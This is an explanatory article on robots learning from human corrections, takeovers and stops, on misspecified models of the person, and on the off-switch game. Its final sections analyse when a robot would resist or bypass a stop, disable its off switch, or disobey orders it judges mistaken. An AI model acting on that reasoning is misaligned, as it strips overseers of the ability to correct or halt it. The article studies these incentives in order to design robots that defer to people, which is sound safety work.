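- A correction ranks above the stretch of motion it replaced, and also above distorted copies of itself.
- In a comparison, the motion the person picked ranks above the one they rejected.

Training then minimises the sum, over all the pairs, of

−log [ exp R(better) / (exp R(better) + exp R(worse)) ]

where R is the reward of a motion. The fraction is the noisily rational model for two options with β = 1. The reward function itself is a small neural network, so nobody has to list the features first. The robot trains three such networks, and where they disagree about which of two motions is better, it can show both motions to the person and ask.

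Fifteen people tested the unified learner against three others on a real robot arm, with five people per task and six inputs per method. The tasks were to carry a cup low over the table, to keep clear of the person, and to scoop and pour. The unified learner had lower regret than two of the alternatives in every task, but it clearly beat the third, which imitates the person's motions directly, only at keeping clear of the person. In a separate test with simulated people, two inputs of each kind taught the robot more than six inputs of one or two kinds, which suggests that mixing the kinds helps.

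In further tests with simulated teachers, Mehta and Losey compared their unified learner, which doesn't need a list of features, with two methods that do. When the list was complete, the unified learner matched both methods at carrying a cup low over the table, did worse than one at avoiding a laptop, and did worse than both at keeping the cup upright. When the list lacked the feature that mattered, it beat both on the laptop and cup tasks. An engineer can probably write a good enough list for an arm that only carries mugs past laptops, but a robot that has to learn unfamiliar jobs is more likely to need the network.

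### What the timing of a push reveals

All these methods start from the moment of contact, but by then the person has already been watching the robot and deciding whether to step in. The largest body of evidence on that decision comes from *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), in which 120 people each spent an hour supervising an arm that put coloured blocks into matching holes. The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning and that they would earn a bonus for each success. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

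Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used these recordings to predict when people would step in. A model that tracked whether the arm was heading straight for the hole, whether its direction was steady and how clearly its motion showed its goal, as well as how far the motion deviated from the best one, did better than a model that used the deviation alone. The usual assumption is that a push becomes more likely as this deviation grows. Removing the distance left to the hole improved most of the predictions. People seem to react to whether the robot is moving as they expect.

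Knowing when the person intervened also helped the robot work out where they wanted the block, but only at the start of a push, when the robot otherwise knew just where the person had taken hold and which way they were first pulling. By the time the person let go, the gripper was usually close to the right hole, and timing added nothing. Timing also stopped helping once the data included pushes from the last tenth of the motion.

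Wang and Fitzgerald (November 2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, separated *when* a person corrects a robot from *how* they correct it. They kept 876 corrections that began within the first 90% of the planned motion, which left enough of the plan to compare with what the person did instead. They made one set of ranked pairs from the lead-up to each correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse and so ranking each moment below the one before. They made another set from the correction itself, ranking each point of the corrected motion above the matching point of the abandoned plan. They trained a separate network on each set to score the robot's behaviour.

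They then tested how well the networks could infer which spot on the board the person had in mind, with a perfect match scoring zero. They also tested how well the networks could predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in.

| Training pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| From the lead-up ("when") | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
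| From the correction ("how") | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |

These figures come from the trials Wang and Fitzgerald used to settle the design of their models. What people did with the arm predicted their goal better than the events leading up to it did, but those events better predicted when people would act. Shuffling the order of the scores made most of the models less accurate, including the one trained on those events, so the forecasts depended on how the scores changed over time as well as on their size.

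A model that combined both networks did well on both tests, and did about as well with people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that timing and content are complementary. The results only partly support this, because the combined model was not significantly better than the lead-up network alone on either test. The tests also differed from a real task such as delivering coffee, because the goal was a point on a board, the networks trained on data in which the right answer was known, and no robot acted on what they learned.

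### Silence and stops

If a push is evidence that something is wrong, the absence of one should be evidence that things are going well. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the person would have been to intervene. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to like or dislike its route. It assumes that someone watching closely would push 60% of the time if they disliked the route and 5% of the time if they liked it. If the delivery passes without a push, the probability that they like the route rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. But someone on the phone might push only 10% of the time even if they disliked the route, in which case the absence of a push raises the probability to just 51%.

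In the block-sorting study, many participants waited until the task was almost over before stepping in, so a robot can infer little from silence halfway through a motion. According to Wang and colleagues, people tended to step in earlier with the robot that seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it when there was no need. The experimenters had instead expected people to trust a competent robot until it was too late to help. A robot will misread both silence and pushes if it assumes that everyone has the same threshold for stepping in, or that the threshold stays the same after a software update.

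Pressing a stop button, by contrast, gives a clear signal at a definite moment but doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. One response is to count the start of any intervention as a negative reward, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) attributes to a method called RLIF. The robot then learns to avoid whatever leads up to interventions, without assuming that the person's own actions were good. Wang and Fitzgerald's lead-up pairs could work similarly, since they use only what happened before the person acted, but their study didn't include stops.

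Both approaches would misinterpret a stop that had nothing to do with the motion. If the person halts the arm because the doorbell rang, the robot may learn to avoid a good route. A robot penalized for being stopped could also avoid the penalty by making itself harder to stop, so a designer has to give it a reason to accept stops as well as a way to learn from them.

### Takeovers as training data

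A *takeover* is an intervention in which the person controls the robot for a while, usually through a remote-control rig, and then hands control back. Takeovers have become a standard source of training data for vision-language-action models. A network trained only on good demonstrations hasn't learned how to recover from mistakes, because the demonstrators rarely made any. One small error puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, where it is likely to make another. An older method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by collecting a person's actions in the situations the robot gets into. In the version most groups now use, the person decides when to take over.

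*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a successor to its π0.5 model. The robot attempts a task many times, and an expert takes over in some of the attempts. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these records to estimate how many steps remain until success. The developers use its estimates to label each action positive or negative, depending on whether it helped, but they label every action in a takeover positive, whatever the estimates. The main network then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the labels included as text. When the robot is in use, its instruction includes the positive label.

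On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, adding this practice more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Takeovers were only part of the method, and T-shirt folding improved over two rounds without any. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes. Taking control disrupts the task, experts vary in how well they do it, and they can't easily improve something as subtle as the robot's overall speed.

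Marking every takeover as good is therefore a convenient assumption. *ROVE* (2026) instead treats takeovers of humanoids as a mixture of good and bad data, because such complex bodies are hard to control remotely. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more specific problem with robot hands that have many joints. If the operator's fingers are in a different pose from the robot's at the moment of takeover, the robot hand jumps to match them. The recording then begins with a movement unrelated to the mistake, like the accidental tilt of the mug. To prevent this, the system rewinds the robot to a point before the failure, shows the operator both poses so that they can line them up, and blends from one set of commands to the other over two seconds.

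Developers also have to decide how much of each run to keep for training. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compares two options on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. After two rounds of takeovers, a robot trained on whole corrected runs got 79.8% of the way through the tasks on average, against 69.8% for one trained only on the stretches under human control. The parts where nobody stepped in evidently helped, but they also made the training set larger, so the result doesn't show that the absence of a takeover was informative in itself.

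The gains from such rounds can be large. In *Recova* (2026), training on takeovers raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5% across tasks that included stacking rings and packing a pencil box. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a paper on a clothes-folding model, recommends this rate of intervention as a practical sign of whether the robot needs more correction data. The rate would also fall if supervisors grew bored or stopped watching, so it needs an independent check. *Recova* provides one by reporting the share of runs that the robot completed by itself, which rose from one in eight to six in seven over the same four rounds.

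Robots can also learn from the moments before a takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) presents a driving model that learns from these moments to describe a developing hazard in words, so that it can anticipate the danger before a person has to act. The model then practises in reconstructions of the same scenes, where it can look for a better response than the expert's.

A push on the coffee arm can change an explicit weight during the same delivery, but the robot usually can't learn from a takeover until the next round of training. The takeover may also change the network for every user. If one person keeps taking over to steer the mug around a laptop, and the developers add those recordings to the shared training data without noting whose they are, the next version may take the detour for people who would rather have their coffee sooner.

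## When the robot's model of the person is wrong

A robot that learns from demonstrations, comparisons or pushes relies on assumptions about the person giving them. It assumes that it has a feature for whatever they care about, that it knows how reliably they choose, that it knows which options they had, and that their mistakes are random. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between such assumptions and reality, and extra data may only make a misspecified robot surer of a wrong answer. The coffee arm can go wrong in four ways:

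| Error | What happens with the mug | What the robot wrongly learns |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | The person pushes the mug away from a plant, and no feature describes the plant | They like slow routes |
| Wrong β | Their hand slips, and the robot treats the slip as deliberate | They want the mug closer to the laptop |
| Wrong options | They guide the arm over the laptop because they can't reach far enough to take it round | They like having the mug over the laptop |
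| Bias mistaken for noise | They look only a few centimetres ahead, so they always swerve late | They don't mind a near miss |

### The cost of overconfidence

The damage from a wrong β is the easiest to calculate. Suppose one hypothesis makes the detour 1 point better than the straight route, and another makes it 1 point worse. Each time the person takes the straight route, the odds shift toward the second hypothesis by a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 if the robot assumes β = 1 and 148 if it assumes β = 5.

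After a week of deliveries, the robot might be 95% sure that the person prefers the detour. Then the person, while distracted, steers the mug straight across once. The robot's belief falls to 88% if β = 1, but to 11% if β = 5, where one slip outweighs the evidence from the whole week.

A few more choices may not fix this. Someone whose true β is 1 picks the worse route 27% of the time, so in three choices they will pick it at least twice about 18% of the time. A robot that started undecided and assumed β = 5 would then be more than 99% sure of the wrong preference. With the correct β, it would be 73% sure after two wrong choices out of three.

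*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a designer who can't measure β should guess low. If the person chooses perfectly, no reward function explains their choices better than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes. But once the person makes a mistake, the true reward function looks exponentially less plausible as the assumed β rises. In simulations, setting β too high led to much worse behaviour, while setting it too low made the learned weights less accurate but did little harm to behaviour.

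A better solution is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues did this in a calibration phase. They told the person what to want, recorded the person's feedback, and found the β that made this feedback most likely. They fitted a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, because a person may be careful at one and clumsy at another. In a simulated grid of coloured tiles, a robot using the fitted βs did about as well as one given the true ones.

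The fitted values also changed which kind of feedback the robot should ask for. It learned more from demonstrations when people were reliable and more from comparisons when people were unreliable. This qualifies the earlier advice from Bıyık and colleagues to start with demonstrations. If the arm is awkward to guide, the robot may learn more when the person chooses between two motions on a screen.

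Seven people then tried the grid task with slippery controls, which made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

The evidence on stops comes only from simulation. Ghosal and colleagues assumed that the person can see the robot's whole planned path and picks the best moment to end it:

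P(stop at time t) ∝ exp(β × reward collected up to t)

Fitting β worked well when simulated people followed this formula. When they were short-sighted, fitting β helped only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Real people also take time to react. If the mug moves at half a metre per second and the person needs half a second to press the button, the formula treats the last 25 cm of motion as if the person chose to allow it.

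Later work lets β vary in more ways. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, since someone may watch the tilt of the mug closely and forget about the laptop. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each comparison that developers use to train language models, according to how reliable that judgement is likely to be. *MAVRL* (2026) uses separate values for demonstrations and comparisons, and simulates stops with a different model, based on how much reward the robot has already lost. But Larian and colleagues still use the same β in their formulas for comparisons, corrections and stops.

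### When no feature explains the input

A robot can also use β to check its own list of features. If the person's behaviour looks random under every weighting the robot can construct, they may care about something that isn't on the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, call the β inferred in this way *situational confidence*. For a demonstration, the method works as follows:

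1. The robot lists candidate weightings and pairs each one with several values of β. All the weightings have the same overall size, so that their values of β are comparable.
2. For each pair, it calculates how likely the demonstration would be, relative to a large sample of other possible motions.
3. It updates the probability of every pair by Bayes' rule.
4. If one weighting with a high β stands out, the robot adopts it. If every weighting fits best with a β near zero, the robot keeps roughly the belief it had before.

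The last step needs no special rule because, at β = 0, every weighting predicts the same random behaviour, so the demonstration gives no evidence for one weighting over another.

Suppose the robot considers two weightings, hurried and careful, and two values of β, 0.1 and 3, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. The hurried weighting gives 1 point to the straight route and 0 to the detour, and the careful weighting gives 0 to the straight route and 1 to the detour. Both give −1 to a long loop that still passes over the laptop. If the person demonstrates the detour, the probability of the careful weighting rises from 50% to 78%. If they demonstrate the loop, perhaps to keep the mug away from the plant, both weightings stay at 50%, while the probability that β is 0.1 rises from 50% to 99%.

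Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people, who guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every weighting.

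The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. The robot could also be underconfident. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but under the robot's formula it was better to lower it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, but all twelve together pointed to the right weighting.

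During a push, there isn't time to compare every weighting with every β. Bobu and colleagues instead compare the push with the smallest one that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × [|actual push|² − |smallest push|²])

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Suppose the only feature is the mug's height. If the person pushes mainly sideways and the mug drops a little, a gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much, so the estimated β is low and the robot should doubt that the person was trying to change the height.

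The robot converts this estimate into a probability p that the push was about a feature it knows, using examples recorded in advance. It then scales down the usual update:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (corrected features − planned features)

In the earlier example of a push, α was 0.2 and the mug spent 1.5 seconds less over the laptop, so the weight on that feature moved from −0.2 to −0.5. If the person was actually protecting the plant and p is 0.1, the weight moves only to −0.23. The penalty for two seconds over the laptop is then 0.46 points, less than the 0.75 points for the detour, so the robot doesn't switch routes.

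Another twelve people corrected the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than the standard update and made the weights shift around less. When it had the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but they didn't feel that it understood them better or did the task better. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

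The biggest limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that the robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise. It may find a wrong weighting that still explains the person's input fairly well, especially when it has many features to combine. Only a larger and more varied set of inputs would expose the mistake. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether its list of features is incomplete or the noisily rational model itself is wrong.

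### Options the person never had

The noisily rational model scores a choice against its alternatives, so the robot has to know which alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

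This kind of error can make a robot learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes having the mug over the laptop but can't reach far enough to guide the arm around it. They can only choose between routes that keep the mug there for 2 or 2.5 seconds, and they pick 2. The robot starts by giving equal probability to weights of −1 and +1 per second, with β = 1. If it used the person's real options, it would assign a 62% probability to their disliking the mug over the laptop. If it assumes instead that they could have chosen 0, 1 or 2 seconds, they appear to have picked the longest time available, and it assigns an 88% probability to their liking it there.

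Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this error in small grid worlds with lava to avoid. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median was zero in every version, because the error usually left the robot's behaviour unchanged. But the average was 2.06, and the worst case 24.7, when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option and also didn't know about some options the person did have. When the robot knew all the person's options but wrongly added others, including the best one, the average was only 0.23.

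They therefore suggest that designers err toward assuming too many options. One of their own tests shows the limits of that advice. The simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because the people hadn't chosen that route, the robot inferred very inaccurate preferences, with a regret of 0.67. The evidence is also limited because the results come from simulated people, and most of the tests used random sets of options.

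More recent models still have to make this assumption, but they make it in different ways. Larian and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between halting and letting the robot finish, while the formula from Ghosal and colleagues treats it as a choice among all the possible stopping times. If someone stops the mug late, a robot using the first model infers only that they preferred stopping to continuing. A robot using the second also infers that they preferred this moment to any earlier one.

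### Biases that look like noise

People also make systematic mistakes, which can include focusing on the next moment, overestimating their control or expecting things to turn out well. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated such biases by changing parts of the equation that an ideal planner uses to weigh present and future rewards. They then tested how well a robot could infer the person's reward function when it knew about the bias and when it assumed noisy rationality.

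A person's bias often helped the robot infer what they wanted, as long as the robot knew about the bias. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour therefore gave the robot more information about their preferences, about 0.70 units compared with 0.004 from the other drivers. In the small random problems that Chan and colleagues also tested, every type of bias except one based on how people perceive gains and losses could be more informative than perfect rationality at the right strength.

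Mistaking the bias for noise was much more harmful than the bias itself. In some cases the robot would have done better to keep its initial belief. In one grid world, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one farther away. The robot wrongly inferred that the two rewards had similar values.

However, a robot may not need an exact model of the bias. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often worked better than assuming noisy rationality. In the mug example, a robot that knows the person looks only a few centimetres ahead can correctly interpret a late swerve as a sign that they care about the laptop, since otherwise they wouldn't have swerved at all.

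Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the robot that assumed noise, so the robot's overconfidence probably caused some of the damage. Later work by Ghosal and colleagues supports this. When simulated people were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moment, fitting β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, close to the 0.05 of a robot that knew the exact biases. But fitting β did not help with optimism, so a lower β can limit the harm from some biases but not all.

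Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone guiding the arm for the first time may need a few deliveries to learn that a full mug spills on fast turns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of what is rewarding improves over time, and points out that noisy rationality alone doesn't describe learning. A robot that gives the first delivery as much weight as the tenth may learn some of the person's early mistakes.

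### How the robot's own behaviour changes the feedback

Even a model fitted to one person can become wrong when the robot changes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, the block-sorting study discussed earlier, compared a robot that would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts with one that would have succeeded in 25%. It analyzed data from 60 people, split between the two robots and three styles of motion. *Legible* motion exaggerates the robot's direction to show early where it is heading, *predictable* motion takes an efficient path, and *illegible* motion heads toward the wrong goals at first.

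People stepped in earlier with the competent robot than with the weaker one. When the motion was legible, they stepped in with 16% of the path remaining for the competent robot and 4% for the weaker one. For predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. According to the paper, people also failed to correct 11.3% of the weaker robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. However, they interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's good motions and only 2.0% of the weaker robot's. This may be because people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a weaker one.

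However, the figures for missed and needless corrections conflict with another result in the paper. Combined with the robots' success rates, they imply that about 26% of the weaker robot's uncorrected motions would have failed, and about 1% of the competent robot's. The paper instead reports 4.1% and 7.1% respectively, so it advises designers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. Swapping the two robots' labels would make the numbers roughly agree, but it would also reverse the finding about who misses mistakes. It is therefore unclear whether people's silence is more trustworthy with the weaker robot or the competent one.

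Legibility had no significant effect on how many corrections people missed or made needlessly. People who pushed harder generally made slightly more precise corrections, but with the weaker robot, effort and precision were less closely linked when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. A designer who wants to treat a hard push as a sign of precision should probably recheck this link after any update that changes how the arm moves.

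### Adding features, asking or holding back

If the person keeps pushing the mug away from a plant, an engineer can add the distance to the plant as a feature. Of the three remedies, only this one lets the robot represent what was missing, but it needs more data and computation. It also makes the next missing feature harder to notice, because a robot with more features can explain more pushes by coincidence. Bobu and colleagues therefore suggest switching to a richer set of features only when confidence is low for every weighting.

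Asking the person about a feature works well when it is already on the robot's list. A demonstration reveals only the product of a feature's weight and its β, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues had twelve people give a real robot arm three more demonstrations in each of several tasks. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Without that question, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse, by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot perform the task. However, the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, and a robot with no feature for the plant couldn't have asked about it.

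Asking takes time, and it can also be unsafe if the arm has to act out the options. In their later study of comparisons, Merker and colleagues showed the motions in simulation because some would have been unsafe on a real arm. Filtering out the unsafe motions would have left people comparing only acceptable behaviour, and a reward function learned from such comparisons tends to score bad behaviour too highly.

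Holding back from learning is the easiest remedy for the robot but often the most annoying for the person, who will have to push the mug away from the plant again on the next delivery. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, plan with its old belief, or ignore the correction and carry on. A robot that learns nothing from a push can still defer by yielding to it. Whether it should defer to someone who may be wrong is a separate question from what it should learn from them.

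## Why an uncertain robot has reason to accept a stop

Suppose the arm is halfway across the table with the mug when someone reaches for the stop button. If the robot simply maximises its estimate of what the person wants, and that estimate favours finishing the delivery, stopping can only lower its score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point about a coffee-fetching robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A capable enough robot might therefore keep people from using the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would do better, by its own estimate, to leave its off switch enabled.

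### The off-switch game

The game has one person and one robot. The robot has an action in mind whose value to the person is U, and it chooses between three options:

- It can act at once, in a way that the person can't stop. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait, show the person what it plans to do, and let them either allow the action or switch the robot off.

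As in any assistance game, the robot tries to maximise value for the person, but only the person knows U. The robot has a belief about U.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so the same must hold on average:

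E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone, which is to act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off otherwise. The two sides are equal only when the robot is already sure whether the action would help or harm. The person's decision works like free information, which can't hurt someone who uses it sensibly.

Say the arm is about to carry the mug over a closed laptop. The action is worth +10 if the person would be happy with it and −20 if they would hate it. The robot estimates the probabilities of these at 0.8 and 0.2.

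- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting scores 4 points more than acting on average, because the person prevents the 20-point loss that would otherwise happen in one case in five.

This works only if the person's decision depends on U. If stops came at random and interrupted half of all actions, waiting would be worth half of 4, and the robot would do better to act. The robot therefore has to treat a stop as evidence that the action was a bad idea. Its uncertainty doesn't have to be about preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know exactly what someone wants and still lack a fact that the person has, such as that the laptop's lid is cracked.

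### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes stop a robot that was doing well or wave through one that wasn't. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.2 × ε × (−20) = 8 − 12ε

Acting is still worth 4, so waiting is better only while ε is below one third. Waiting may also lower the payoff by an amount c, since the arm has to halt or hold its load. At ε = 0.1, waiting is worth 6.8 − c, so it is better than acting only if c is below 2.8. If each second of delay takes away half a point, as in the earlier detour example, the robot can wait up to 5.6 seconds for an answer before acting becomes the better choice.

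Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

Under the noisily rational formula, which accounts for mistakes, the person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). At β = 0.1, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. At β = 0.05, the person allows the good action 62% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting.

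If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting has a compact form:

gain = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(reversal)

The slope is how quickly the chance that the person permits the action rises with U, so it measures how well the person tells good actions from bad ones. P(reversal) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss those reversals would cause if they were random. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot grows less certain or the person more discerning, and less attractive as the action looks more clearly good or bad.

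Real beliefs often don't look like bell curves. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of error:

value of waiting = P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × average loss

ε combines two mistakes that can be treated separately. If the person stops a good action with probability n and fails to stop a bad one with probability m, waiting in the example is worth 8 − 8n − 4m. Waiting is therefore no worse than acting if the person never stops a good action, even if they miss every bad one. Stopping half of the good actions removes the whole advantage of waiting, even if the person catches every bad one.

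People supervising a real arm seem to be well within these limits. In the block-sorting study described earlier, the highest rates for either robot were 9.8% for needless interruptions and 11.3% for missed mistakes. With both rates, waiting is worth about 6.8, against 4 for acting. Kitchen work differs from block sorting, and the stakes here are invented, but the person would have to be much less reliable than that before the robot had reason to bypass them.

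The result also depends on how easily the person can undo a stop. In the formula, a needless stop loses the whole 10 points. If the person can restart the delivery with a word, it might lose only 1, and waiting would be worth 8 − 4.8ε. The robot would then have reason to wait for anyone who errs less than 83% of the time. A designer can therefore give the robot more reason to accept stops by making them easy to undo.

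### Learning U from the person's choices

In both models, the robot's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot forms that belief. The person first sends a message made up of choices between options. The robot uses these choices to learn the person's utility function, a score for each option, and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The person is *boundedly rational*, meaning they choose sensibly within limits. In one version, random noise affects how they value each option. In another, they can't tell apart options of nearly equal value.

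With random noise, there are four cases:

| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has no uncertainty | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on how much error and uncertainty there is |

A robot therefore has reason to defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about what they want, but that uncertainty doesn't guarantee that deferring is best. If communicating has any downside, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs, because that person can't tell it anything it doesn't already assume.

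Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a belief over many possible functions deferred in some cases, and the three approximations used to calculate that belief gave similar results.

They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, and they count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. For a physical arm, the two differ, because an arm that sets off without asking will still stop when someone presses the button, unless it does something to prevent that. The simulations are good evidence that a robot with a single estimate will calculate no benefit from asking, but weaker evidence that it would resist a stop.

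The way developers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone with two conflicting aims, such as protecting the laptop and getting the coffee quickly. If a comparison forces them to pick one motion, they may favour the laptop today and speed tomorrow. The robot will treat this inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to them. Letting people answer that they can't rank the two motions would avoid the problem.

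### Obeying orders or inferring what someone wants

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked whether a robot should follow orders in general, not just orders to stop. In their model, the person orders an action in each round, and the robot either obeys or does something else. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to infer the weights in the person's reward function, then takes the action that scores best under those weights.

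If the robot's model of the person is correct, the inferring robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. In the coffee example, someone who prefers the detour by 1 point and has a β of 1 will order it only 73% of the time. An obedient robot takes the worse route on the other 27% of deliveries. A robot that has seen enough orders to learn the preference takes the detour every time, which means disobeying 27% of the orders. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. The more mistakes someone makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling them, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

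This reverses if the robot has the wrong features. In simulations with ten features and ten possible actions, robots that lacked some features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. If the person orders a detour to protect a plant that the robot has no feature for, the robot may conclude that they have made another mistake and take the straight route. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still learned the right preferences eventually.

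If a robot uses no prior belief and picks the weights that best explain the person's orders, a wrong β doesn't affect its actions, because changing β only rescales all the weights together. The theoretically best robot does use a prior, so a wrong β can change what it does. The simpler robot is also at least as likely to follow the person's first order as any other robot that infers preferences from orders.

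Milli and colleagues used that property to test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. With the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot's features probably can't express what the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and just as well when none were.

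The robot can follow an order it can't explain while learning little from it, as Bobu and colleagues suggested for pushes. Milli and colleagues advise that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

### How the reason to defer can disappear

The off-switch argument gets weaker as the robot learns. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 but raises the probability that the action is good.

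| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot has less reason to accept a correction as it becomes more confident. A designer would want this if the confidence is justified, because the person has less to correct. But a robot can also become confident for bad reasons, such as a β set too high. It then has almost no reason to accept a correction just when its estimate is least reliable.

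Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies would restore its incentive to accept a stop, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this also made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also note that their game gives the robot only one source of information, the person's decision about the switch. With other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

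When the person and the robot observe different things, giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites this result from Garber and colleagues. Waiting itself conveys information, which changes how the person responds.

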